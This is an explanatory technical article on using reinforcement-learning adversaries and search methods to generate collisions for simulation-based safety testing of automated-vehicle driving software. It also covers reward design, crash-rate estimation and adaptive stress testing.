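# Training simulated traffic to cause collisions: adversarial background vehicles, deep reinforcement learning and high-dimensional search

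## Testing a driving system in simulated traffic

Developers use simulated traffic to test much of the software that drives automated vehicles. In one type of test, a learning program controls some of the simulated cars around the automated vehicle and earns a reward whenever that vehicle crashes or nearly crashes. With enough training, the program finds traffic situations that the driving software handles badly, and engineers can fix the software before anyone encounters those situations on a road.

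Driving software usually has three parts (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*). Perception turns camera, radar and laser (lidar) data into the locations of nearby objects. Planning predicts where those objects will go and picks a path for the car. Control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Tests with hostile traffic mostly target the planner. For example, if a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, the planner has a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake, hold its speed or move over, and braking too hard may cause a rear-end collision.

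*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, a review of 110 studies by Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), gives the usual objections to road tests, the obvious way to check a driving system's decisions: they are risky, expensive and slow, and they still miss the rare situations that matter most. A simulator lets engineers replay the same dangerous situation with a later version of the software.

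### The mileage argument

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If a vehicle has a failure rate of F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than F, the tester needs enough clean miles to push that chance down to 5%:

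$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.95)}{\ln(1 - F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That is the cheapest case, because it assumes that nobody dies along the way. Measuring a rate takes failures to count. To pin the death rate down to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculated, a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths. The miles needed for their three questions, all at 95% confidence, look like this:

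| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failure on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

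The human benchmark has changed slightly since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which would shift the first figure to between 214 and 272 million miles. The same formula appears in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that if a failure occurs, the tester cannot make up for it by driving further, because extending the test would raise the odds of passing an unsafe system. If the failure is serious enough, the system has to be changed and the test started again.

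Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the first figure. The company, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Its own data, drawn from the crash reports that US regulators require, show 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, had already found a clear difference at about 50 million miles, where Waymo's involvement in crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). So common crashes can be counted on the road, as the right-hand column of the table would suggest. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it still has too few miles for a statistically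 significant comparison.

The mileage argument still holds mostly as a point about timing. Waymo gathered its evidence after putting the cars into service, and its totals pool many versions of the software. A newly changed planner has no road miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore listed simulation among the methods that would have to supplement road driving. The required mileage, three divided by a tiny rate, is just as large in simulation, but simulated miles are cheap and the tester can choose which ones to drive.

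### Scenarios, collisions and near misses

The *test vehicle* is the automated vehicle whose driving system is being tested. Papers also call it the ego vehicle, the AV or the victim. Every other simulated vehicle is a *background vehicle*. An *adversarial policy* is a learned rule that chooses a background vehicle's manoeuvres to make the test vehicle crash or nearly crash.

A *scenario* is a starting traffic situation and everything the vehicles then do over a stretch of time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write the driving environment as a list:

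$$x = [s(0), u(0), u(1), \dots, u(k)]$$

Here s(0) holds the position, speed and heading of every vehicle at the start, and each u holds the manoeuvres of all the background vehicles at one time step. The test vehicle's manoeuvres are missing from the list because its driving system chooses them in response to the other vehicles. The same x can therefore lead to a crash or end harmlessly, depending on how early the planner brakes.

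In a simulator, two vehicles have a *collision* when their outlines overlap. A count of collisions treats a scrape in a car park the same as a head-on crash, so testers often record the speed difference at impact as well. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

A *near miss* is a moment when a collision almost happened. The standard measure of how close a collision is is *time-to-collision*, the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the test vehicle is 20 m behind another car and gaining on it at 5 m/s, the time-to-collision is 20 / 5 = 4 seconds. Time-to-collision is undefined when the car behind is not faster, because the gap is not closing.

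Time-to-collision assumes that both cars hold their present speeds. A 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives 4 seconds, but if the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² and the one behind does not react, they collide in 2 seconds. The measure also doesn't show how hard the following car must brake to avoid a crash. An 80 m gap closing at 20 m/s also gives 4 seconds, but if the car in front holds its speed, the following car must brake at 2.5 m/s², compared with about 0.6 m/s² for the 20 m gap. Ding and colleagues therefore list measures based on distance and on the deceleration needed to avoid a crash alongside those based on time. For crossing paths, testers use *post-encroachment time*, the interval between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another arriving on it.

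### Finding failures and measuring crash rates

"Testing for crashes" can mean either *failure search* or *crash-rate estimation*. Failure search means looking for scenarios in which the test vehicle fails, regardless of how often they would occur. Crash-rate estimation means measuring how often the test vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic.

Suppose a search finds that the test vehicle can crash when a car cuts in 6 m ahead and brakes at once. An engineer can start fixing the flaw immediately, but the search doesn't show how often it would cause a crash on the road. If human drivers cut in this way once in 10 million miles and the test vehicle crashes half the time, the flaw adds 5 crashes per 100 million miles. If they do it once in 10 billion miles, it adds almost none. A system with one common flaw can easily be more dangerous than one with fifty rare flaws. A search that finds no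 crashes is weak evidence of safety, because the search method may have been poor.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, compared a test vehicle's crash rates in ordinary and adversarial simulated traffic. They first simulated about 234 million drives of 400 m on a two-lane highway in a *naturalistic driving environment*, meaning simulated traffic whose vehicles make each manoeuvre as often as recorded human drivers do. The test vehicle crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of the drives, or about 37 times. They then ran 3.15 million drives in which trained background vehicles turned dangerous at selected moments, and the test vehicle crashed in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of them, or about ten thousand times. The second rate is about 20,000 times the first, so it can't be taken as the crash rate in ordinary traffic. To recover the ordinary rate,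 Feng and colleagues had to weight each crash by how likely it was in naturalistic traffic.

Liu and colleagues want an independent assessor to run two tests: a pass-or-fail test on set scenarios, such as cut-ins at various levels of risk, and a separate test that estimates the crash rate. As one reason, they cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that holds generally, a tester who looks only for bizarre situations will miss the ordinary conditions in which most crashes happen.

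### Reinforcement learning, with a car cutting in

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical score for its actions, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high scores more common.

Suppose the test vehicle is in the right lane of a two-lane highway, and the learner controls a background vehicle a little ahead in the left lane. The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the current moment, in this case the position, speed and lane of each car. The *action* is what the learner does next, such as holding its speed, accelerating, braking or changing lane. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. For example, the policy might be to cut in with probability 0.2 when the background vehicle is 12 m ahead and slightly slower than the test vehicle. The simulator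 then moves every car forward one step, with the test vehicle's own planner choosing its response, and returns the new state and a *reward*. An *episode* is one run, from the starting situation to a crash or a time limit. In their failure search, Feng and colleagues gave a reward of 20 points for an episode in which the test vehicle crashed and zero for any other.

In adversarial testing, the learner generates the traffic and the ego vehicle is part of the environment, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*. Usually the learner is the ego vehicle. In the default task described in *Highway*, the Farama Foundation's documentation page for the simulator highway-env, the learner drives for 40 seconds among 50 other vehicles on four lanes, earns points for speed and for keeping right, and loses a point if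 it collides.

A *value function* gives the total reward the learner can expect from a given state onward if it keeps to its policy. When the only reward is one point for a crash, the value of a state is the probability that the episode will end in a crash. It might be 0.02 with the background vehicle 40 m ahead and 0.10 at 12 m. Dropping back from 40 m to 12 m earns no reward, but it raises the value, so the learner can recognize it as a good move before any crash happens. A *deep Q-network* is a neural network that estimates the value of each available action in a state, so the learner can pick the action with the highest estimate.

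The other main approach adjusts the policy directly. A *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that expected reward goes up:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and R is the total reward of the episode. Training runs many episodes and makes every action taken in the rewarded ones slightly more likely. Suppose a single number, the log-odds of cutting in, sets the 0.2 above, and cutting in from that state leads to a crash one time in four, while staying put never does. With one point per crash, the gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04, and adding it to the log-odds raises the probability of cutting in from 0.200 to 0.206. Training consists of many such small updates. If no episode in a batch ends in a crash, R is zero throughout and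 the policy doesn't change, which is why the rarity of crashes is such an obstacle to learning. *Proximal policy optimisation*, which Feng and colleagues used for their failure search, is a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy.

### Simulators

The simulator a tester needs depends on which part of the driving system they are testing. Ding and colleagues note that testing perception requires images and lidar points, while testing planning and control only requires representing other road users by their trajectories or by policies that control them.

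SUMO and highway-env model only how vehicles move. SUMO is an open-source package that simulates every vehicle individually over large road networks, and outside programs can control it through its interfaces (Eclipse SUMO's *Simulation of Urban MObility*). A learning agent can use these interfaces to drive a background vehicle. SUMO is still being updated. Banse (2026), in *Eclipse SUMO 1.27.1 Is Now Available!*, announced a bug-fix release in June 2026, and the team's October minutes list another release for the same year (Eclipse SUMO's *SUMO Developer Meetings 2026* (2026)). highway-env is a much smaller set of simple driving tasks for reinforcement learning research.

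CARLA also models sensors. It renders a three-dimensional town with a video-game engine and produces the camera, radar and lidar data that a real car would receive. It has two lines, one on an older version of the engine and one on a newer version, and in *release 0.10.0* (2024) CARLA's developers expected both to continue for the foreseeable future. As of April 2026, the latest release on the project's page was version 0.9.16, from September 2025, on the older engine (CARLA). According to *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025), that version can also re-render a scene learned from real sensor recordings, with the camera moved or a trajectory altered. MetaDrive, another open-source simulator, computes vehicle physics on road maps that it assembles automatically, and can add camera and lidar views on request.

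Motion-only simulators such as SUMO run fast, which matters when a learner needs millions of episodes, but they usually give the planner the exact position of every car. A crash in SUMO therefore points to a bad decision by the planner, not a perception error, and a crash-free record there doesn't show how a vehicle would behave if it failed to detect a lorry in the rain.

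## Training background vehicles to cause collisions

In an ordinary simulation, a fixed model of human behaviour drives the cars around the test vehicle. Adversarial testing replaces that model with a learning agent in one or more of those cars.

### The adversarial decision process

Researchers treat the problem as a *Markov decision process*, a model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It includes a transition rule as well as the states, actions and rewards described earlier.

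*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses about the smallest setup possible, with one test vehicle and one background vehicle on a two-lane highway in highway-env. The state is eight numbers that give each car's position and velocity along and across the road. The learner has five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down or carry on as it is.

The transition rule gives the next state:

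$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, b_t, e_t)$$

Here a_t is the learner's manoeuvre, b_t covers any background vehicles that the learner doesn't control, e_t is the test vehicle's manoeuvre, and F is the simulator's physics. The test vehicle's driving system chooses e_t by a rule hidden from the learner, which observes only the resulting state. This makes it a *black-box* test, so the same method works on a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a supplier's planner whose code the tester can't read.

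The adversarial policy π_θ(a|s) is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights θ to maximise the expected total reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With one point per crash and γ close to 1, J is roughly the probability of a crash. A lower γ favours quick crashes. At 0.95, the value Humeniuk and colleagues use, a crash ten steps away is worth 0.60 points.

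All this assumes that the test vehicle drives by the same rules throughout. If its software kept learning too, the same manoeuvre in the same state would lead to different results as training went on. Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore froze the network that drove their test vehicle. They also started the learner from a copy of that network, so it could already drive.

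### The training loop

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, give a plain account of how a deep Q-network learns. Applied to a background vehicle, with Humeniuk and colleagues' settings as the example, training goes like this:

1. The simulator sets up a starting scene. Both cars travel at 25 m/s, with the background vehicle 32 to 80 m ahead.
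2. The learner reads the state and picks a manoeuvre. With probability ε it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the manoeuvre with the highest estimated value. ε starts at 1 and falls to 0.05 over the first fifth of training.
3. The test vehicle's driving system reads the same scene and responds. Any other vehicles follow their usual models, and the simulator moves everything forward one step.
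4. The simulator checks for a collision and works out the reward. It stores the state, the manoeuvre, the reward and the new state in a memory.
5. The training program draws a random batch from the memory. For each stored manoeuvre, it nudges the network's estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next manoeuvre.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the cars collide or 40 steps have passed, and then a new scene begins.

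Step 5 credits a cut-in for a crash that comes several manoeuvres later. If the last manoeuvre before a crash earns one point, its estimated value moves towards 1. The manoeuvre before that earned nothing, but it led to a state that is now worth 1, so its estimate moves towards 0.95, and the one before that towards 0.90. To keep these targets from shifting with every update, a deep Q-network computes them from a second copy of the network that it refreshes only occasionally.

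After training, the tester can switch off the policy's random choices, run it from new scenes and count the collisions. Some researchers also count the collisions that happen during training. This is reasonable for failure search, because a flaw found during training is still a flaw. But a count from training includes collisions from early, nearly random driving, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the finished policy is.

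### Replacing the drivers around the test vehicle

Two years before their work on dense reinforcement learning, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this process to highway traffic with many background vehicles. Write x, as before, for the starting state followed by all the background manoeuvres. The probability of a crash is then

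$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_x P(\text{crash} \mid x)\; P(s(0)) \prod_k \pi(u(k) \mid s(k))$$

The first factor depends on the test vehicle and the second on how traffic is arranged at the start. The product is the background drivers' policy, which in ordinary traffic comes from recorded human driving. Sun and colleagues replace that policy with a learned one that maximizes the sum.

In the earlier cut-in example, suppose human drivers 12 m ahead of the test vehicle cut in at one of every 10,000 opportunities, and a quarter of those cut-ins end in a crash. The crash probability is then 1 in 40,000 per opportunity. A policy that cuts in 90% of the time raises it to 0.225, 9,000 times as high, even though the test vehicle drives exactly as before.

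The learner has 33 manoeuvres to choose from: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. At each step it controls only the background vehicle nearest to the test vehicle, and the others drive normally. Controlling two at once would mean 33 × 33 = 1,089 combinations per step, and each additional vehicle would multiply that by 33. But the nearest vehicle isn't always the most dangerous, because a car alongside may be harmless while another further ahead is about to brake.

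The learner is a *dueling* deep Q-network, which splits each estimate into two parts:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{33}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

V is the value of being in the state, and A is how much better or worse one manoeuvre is than the average. On a highway the choice of manoeuvre usually matters little. If the nearest car is 60 m away, none of the 33 manoeuvres will cause a crash in the next second. An ordinary network has to learn this separately for each manoeuvre, whereas a dueling network learns about V from any manoeuvre tried.

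The reward is +1 when a background vehicle hits the test vehicle, −1 when background vehicles hit each other, and 0 otherwise. The penalty discourages collisions between background vehicles because they provide no information about the test vehicle.

With this policy the crash rate was 0.286, compared with about 10⁻⁶ in ordinary traffic. Sun and colleagues describe this as a roughly three-million-fold increase, but their figures give an increase of about 290,000-fold. Because the comparison is only with ordinary traffic, it doesn't show that the policy finds crashes faster than another search method would.

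How much the baseline matters is clear from the experiment by Doreste and colleagues. With a standard car-following model driving the car in front, their test vehicle failed in 1% of test episodes. When that car picked its manoeuvres at random, the test vehicle failed in 39%, and with the trained learner it failed in 95%. So the learner looks 95 times better than ordinary traffic and about 2.4 times better than random driving. (Their cars started only 0.5 to 2 m apart, which helps to explain why random driving did so well.)

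The 0.286 figure is also specific to one test vehicle. The crash rate was 10% against a different vehicle whose driving was itself learned.

Some of the crashes may not be possible on a real road, because they may depend on manoeuvres that never occur in the recorded driving data. The learner can choose such manoeuvres in the main run, but Sun and colleagues also tried a bounded version that forbids them.

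A learned policy tends to produce many versions of the same crash, and an engineer doesn't want to watch them all. Each crash is a long list of numbers describing the motion of several cars over several seconds. Principal component analysis finds the few combinations of those numbers that vary most between crashes, which reduces each crash to a point in a space with few dimensions. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby points. Sun and colleagues select a representative crash from each group, plus the outliers, for study. Humeniuk and colleagues similarly group crashes, but describe each one as a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collides". This reduces about 200 distinct failures per test vehicle to about 12 patterns. Either method sorts only the crashes that the search found, so it can't reveal flaws that the search never triggered.

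### Ramming from behind and braking in front

Testers were already automating the search for failures in 1992, when Schultz and colleagues used genetic algorithms to find test cases that made the controllers of autonomous aircraft fail. These algorithms create new candidates from the best ones found so far.

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied deep reinforcement learning to the problem for cars. To benchmark collision avoidance, they proposed training an adversary against each of several systems and comparing how hard each system was to crash.

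The method was tested on two driving systems in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. One drove with a policy learned through deep reinforcement learning. The other, a driver program called Olethros, used model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the car's motion. The adversary trained with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method that outputs exact control values instead of picking from a list. At each step, its reward was 200 points if it was in a collision with the test vehicle and zero otherwise, minus the distance between the two cars.

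The adversary needed about 470 episodes to converge against Olethros and 890 against the learned driver. The trained adversary hit Olethros after 22 seconds on average and the learned driver after 51. Behzadan and Munir concluded that the learned driver was more resilient. The number of episodes depends on the adversary's network and settings as much as on the test vehicle, so they asked that every comparison use the same network and settings.

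Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, objected to the kind of crash this produced. In Behzadan and Munir's examples, the adversary rammed the test vehicle from behind at high speed. A driver can do little to avoid this, and on a real road the adversary would be at fault. The 22 and 51 seconds may therefore partly measure how hard each car was to catch.

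Their own adversary drove in front of the test vehicle on a straight highway. The test vehicle tried to keep a *time headway* (the time it would take to cover the gap at its current speed) of 2 seconds. The adversary controlled only its own acceleration, choosing a new value between −6 and 2 m/s² every 40 milliseconds. Its reward at each step was the inverse of the headway, capped at 100, so a 2-second headway gave 0.5 points and a half-second headway gave 2. Each episode lasted five minutes or until a collision. Road friction changed between episodes, and neither car could observe it.

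Kuutti and colleagues tested two neural networks as followers. One had learned by imitation, copying example driving, and the other by reinforcement learning. They repeated the test with four speed ranges for the car in front, with five training runs of 2,500 episodes each:

| Speed range of the car in front | Imitation learning: collisions per run | Imitation learning: episodes before the first collision | Reinforcement learning: collisions per run |
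|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 487 | 563 | 0 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644 | 579 | 2 |
| 12–30 m/s | 800 | 245 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315 | 1,031 | 1.2 |

In total, the imitation follower crashed 11,227 times and the other follower 16 times. The imitation follower accelerated to close the gap whenever the headway was above 2 seconds, even if the car in front was already braking. The adversary learned to exploit this flaw by opening a gap, waiting for the follower to approach fast and then braking as hard as it could.

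Earlier tests had suggested the opposite. In 10 hours of simulated driving behind a car with hand-designed manoeuvres, neither follower crashed, and the imitation follower kept a safer distance, with a minimum headway of 1.7 seconds against the other's 1.1. An engineer relying on those tests would have picked the wrong network. The adversarial comparison is the best result in the early work because both followers faced the same adversary with the same training budget.

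The claim that adversarial training beats manual testing is weaker. The manual test lasted ten hours, or 120 five-minute episodes, but even in the easiest setting the adversary needed 245 episodes, about 20 hours, before its first collision. A longer manual test might have found the flaw too.

Kuutti and colleagues also noticed that each training run settled on one way of causing crashes, which varied between runs. In one run the adversary kept speeding up and slowing down until the follower misjudged it, while in another it slowed right down, sped away and then braked. Several short runs may therefore reveal more flaws than one long run.

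### What each reward encourages

A reward given only for crashes is hard to exploit. Feng and colleagues gave 20 points for a crash in their failure search, and Sun and colleagues gave +1, and the learner can earn these only by causing a crash. But it gets no reward until its first crash, and dense reinforcement learning is one way to address this. Every crash also earns the same reward, so the learner gets as much for ramming the tested vehicle as for exposing a flaw in it.

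Most designers therefore add *shaping*, meaning small rewards along the way for getting closer to a crash. The learner may then collect the small rewards and neglect the crash. Giamattei and colleagues saw this happen in CARLA, where their learner controlled the car in front of TransFuser, a neural driving system. It earned the inverse of the distance between the cars at each step and a million points for a collision. On two of the three routes, the learner found that it could steer to move backwards towards the test vehicle. This led to collisions on the right-turn route. On the left-turn route, it brought the cars closer together but caused fewer collisions than random driving, and the million points made little difference because the learner rarely received them.

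Behzadan and Munir's reward may have had a related fault. They report total rewards of 13,900 and 15,400, and a single step can earn at most 200. If those are totals for one episode, the adversary spent at least 70 steps in collision, earning points for staying in contact with the test vehicle, and one clean hit would have earned far less.

Time-based rewards avoid some of this, because a car that keeps a constant short distance has no time-to-collision and so earns nothing. But a car can still collect a reward for low time-to-collision by repeatedly rushing at the test vehicle and veering off at the last moment. A designer can also reward the change in closeness from one step to the next, so that approaching earns points, retreating loses them, and keeping a constant distance earns nothing.

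Doreste and colleagues combined several of these ideas. Their learner loses points when it pulls away from the test vehicle and gains points for closeness only while the gap is shrinking. It also earns the ordinary driving score for speed and keeping right, which discourages wild manoeuvres. The episode ends as soon as the test vehicle overtakes, so the learner cannot ram it from behind.

The balance between the per-step rewards and the collision reward matters too. In the design by Humeniuk and colleagues, the learner earns up to one point per step for being inside a safe distance, and 30 points for a collision, but only if it left the test vehicle enough room to react. Staying at half the safe distance for all 40 steps would earn 20 points, so a collision that counts still earns more. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports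 that many generators still reward any collision, which mixes crashes that a reasonable driver would have avoided with ones that nobody could have.

The adversary's reward can also depend on which vehicles collide. In Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary earns 1 point if only the test vehicle collides, 0.5 if both do, and −1 if only the adversary does. This encourages it to make the test vehicle hit a third car, a goal that Behzadan and Munir had suggested but didn't test. The evidence that this works is thin, since Srinivasan and colleagues report that the test vehicle's own reward fell but don't give collision rates.

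The last design, from *GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024), defines the goal as a list of conditions that describe the crash, for example that the distance between the cars reaches zero while the adversary never accelerates or brakes harder than 8 m/s² or steers by more than 0.7 radians. The learner loses one point per step until every condition holds, which trains it to meet them quickly. For cut-ins, the goal also limits the angle between the cars to stop the adversary from driving into the side of the test vehicle.

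A goal like this gives no more guidance than a reward for crashes alone, and a standard learning method, soft actor-critic, failed on all three tasks. *Hindsight experience replay* gets round this. When an attempt ends 6 m from the test vehicle instead of hitting it, the training program also stores it as a success at the goal "get within 6 m", so the method can learn from failed attempts. With this addition and a more sample-efficient learner, the method learned all three tasks. But the tester has to describe the crash in advance, so the method is better at producing a known type of crash than at finding an unknown one.

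### Choosing the scenario in advance

An older search method fixes the scenario before it runs. The tester picks numbers such as the starting gap, the two speeds and the moment when the car in front brakes. The simulator runs the scenario, and the search program scores the result and picks better numbers for the next run. The background vehicle follows its script whatever the test vehicle does. If the test vehicle brakes early, a scripted car cuts into empty road, whereas a learned policy can wait and cut in later. GOOSE falls between the two approaches, because its learner redraws the adversary's whole path after each ten-second simulation but can't change it during one.

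The evidence on whether reacting helps is mixed, though one would expect it to. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning beat random testing on TransFuser. Giamattei and colleagues repeated the study and found that a software setting had switched off the collision sensors for the random tests only. With the sensors on, there was no statistically significant difference between the two methods.

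The learner in that study kept its estimates in a table with one row per state. The state had 19 variables, most of them continuous, so the learner almost never encountered the same state twice and could rarely reuse an estimate. Giamattei and colleagues then tried a deep Q-network, which can generalise between similar states, and rewarded it only for collisions between the test vehicle and the car in front. It found about twice as many collisions as random testing on two routes and fewer on the third. In many of the collisions, the car in front hit a roadside obstacle and stopped with its tail in the lane, and TransFuser drove into it.

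Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared a learned adversary with *cross-entropy search*, which draws scenario parameters at random, keeps those that came closest to a crash, and draws the next batch from around them. The adversary had to make the cars behind it crash while staying safe itself. In a single-lane platoon, the learned adversary found 104 failures in 1,000 simulations and the search found 528. On a multi-lane highway, the learned adversary found 155 and the search found 118. But each simulation took 7.2 seconds with the learned adversary and 2.2 with the search, so the search still found about two and a half times as many failures per second of computing. Chang and colleagues suggest that the search did better in the platoon partly because the script they gave it already suited that scenario.

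In highway tests by Humeniuk and colleagues, a genetic algorithm that planned the background vehicle's manoeuvres in advance found more failures than a reinforcement learner from Doreste and colleagues that was rewarded for collisions. However, the tests counted only collisions in which the test vehicle had enough room to react, and the learner's reward didn't distinguish these from other collisions. Another learner, whose reward did make this distinction, beat the genetic algorithm.

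The best method combined reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm. It used 3,000 of its 4,000 test runs to train the learner, then replayed the recorded manoeuvres from new starting positions and speeds chosen by the genetic algorithm. This found 60–70% more failures than using all 4,000 runs for training. A learner trains only from the starting scenes it is given, and those can be a narrow sample.

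### Attacks on cameras, and training a better driver

The word "adversarial" also refers to attacks on perception, such as a pattern of stickers on a road sign that makes camera software misread it. An adversarial background vehicle creates danger by how it drives, while the sensor data stay accurate. Kuutti and colleagues deliberately never alter what the follower observes, so that each collision reflects a weakness in how the follower drives.

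Perception errors can be cleanly separated from planning errors only when the tester gives the planner exact positions. TransFuser turns camera and lidar data into a planned path within a single network, so when it hit the back of a stopped car, the crash alone doesn't show whether it failed to detect the car or detected it and failed to react.

Robust training uses the same kind of adversary to improve the driving system rather than to find its failures. Doreste and colleagues did both. After finding the failures, they froze the adversary and resumed training the test vehicle against it for 2,000 episodes. The test vehicle's failure rate in testing fell from 95% to zero, mainly because it learned to slow to the minimum speed and keep its distance. They acknowledge that this may be worse driving if few real drivers behave like the adversary.

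The zero also applies only to that one adversary. A new adversary trained against the improved vehicle might find other ways to crash it. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) addresses this by alternating between training the adversary and training the driving system, on left turns across traffic in SUMO. An independent check of the result requires an adversary that the driving system has never trained against.

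## Which collisions are worth finding

Suppose an adversary rams the test vehicle from behind, as Behzadan and Munir's did, while a lorry ahead leaves the test vehicle no room to escape. The adversary earns its full reward, but an engineer who replays the crash finds nothing to fix.

This crash lacks three properties that make a collision useful to a tester. It isn't *likely*, because drivers rarely accelerate into the car ahead. It isn't *avoidable*, because even a competent driver in the test vehicle's place could not have prevented it. And after the first few times it isn't *new*, because a learner that has found a reliable way to get its reward keeps repeating it. A collision can have one property without the others. For example, children do run out between parked cars, but the driver often has no time to stop, so such a collision can be likely without being avoidable.

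### Likely: the most probable path to a crash

A tester can nearly always produce some failure. For example, no driving system can avoid an oncoming car that swerves across the centre line at the last moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) therefore look for the most probable failure. They developed the method for aircraft and used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system.

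The learner controls the *disturbances*, meaning everything random in the simulation, such as wind, sensor errors and the movements of other road users. The tester supplies a model p(x|s), the probability of disturbance x in state s, from expert judgement or from data. The model treats disturbances at different times as independent, so the probability of a whole path is a product, and the search looks for

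$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

where E is the set of failure states.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, not a product. The logarithm turns one into the other, since log(ab) = log a + log b. The logarithm also always increases, so the path with the largest sum of logs has the largest product too. (Lee and colleagues put this step down to the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is in fact concave, but the step only needs it to be increasing.) The requirement that the path end in failure becomes a reward at the last step:

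$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here R_E is a fixed bonus and d is the miss distance, which lets the learner rank runs without a crash by how close they came to one. The discount factor has to be 1, because a smaller value would reduce the penalty for an improbable disturbance if it came late.

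As an example, let the learner control the car in front of the test vehicle for two steps. At each step, the model says that this car holds its speed with probability 0.90, brakes gently with probability 0.09 and brakes hard with probability 0.01. These are four of the nine possible paths:

| Manoeuvres | Probability | Sum of logs | Outcome | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
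| Hold, hold | 0.81 | −0.21 | Miss by 20 m | −20.21 | −20.21 |
| Gentle, gentle | 0.0081 | −4.82 | Miss by 2 m | −6.82 | −6.82 |
| Gentle, hard | 0.0009 | −7.01 | Crash | −7.01 | 92.99 |
| Hard, hard | 0.0001 | −9.21 | Crash | −9.21 | 90.79 |

With no bonus, the best path is to brake gently twice and miss by 2 m, because the miss loses 2 points but avoiding the hard braking saves 2.2. With a bonus of 100, both crashes score higher than every miss, and the crash that is nine times as probable scores higher than the other. So the gap between the bonus and the miss penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the penalties for improbable actions on the way to a crash.

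The crash probability is the total probability of all paths that end in a crash, not just the winning path. The two crash paths in the table already add up to 0.0010.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to cars. The test vehicle approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour (11.2 m/s). It treats the nearest pedestrian on the road as a vehicle to stop behind, and it ignores anyone who hasn't yet stepped onto the road. At each step, the learner sets two accelerations for each pedestrian and four errors in the position and velocity that the car's sensors report. A collision scores 0, and a run without one scores −10,000, minus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.

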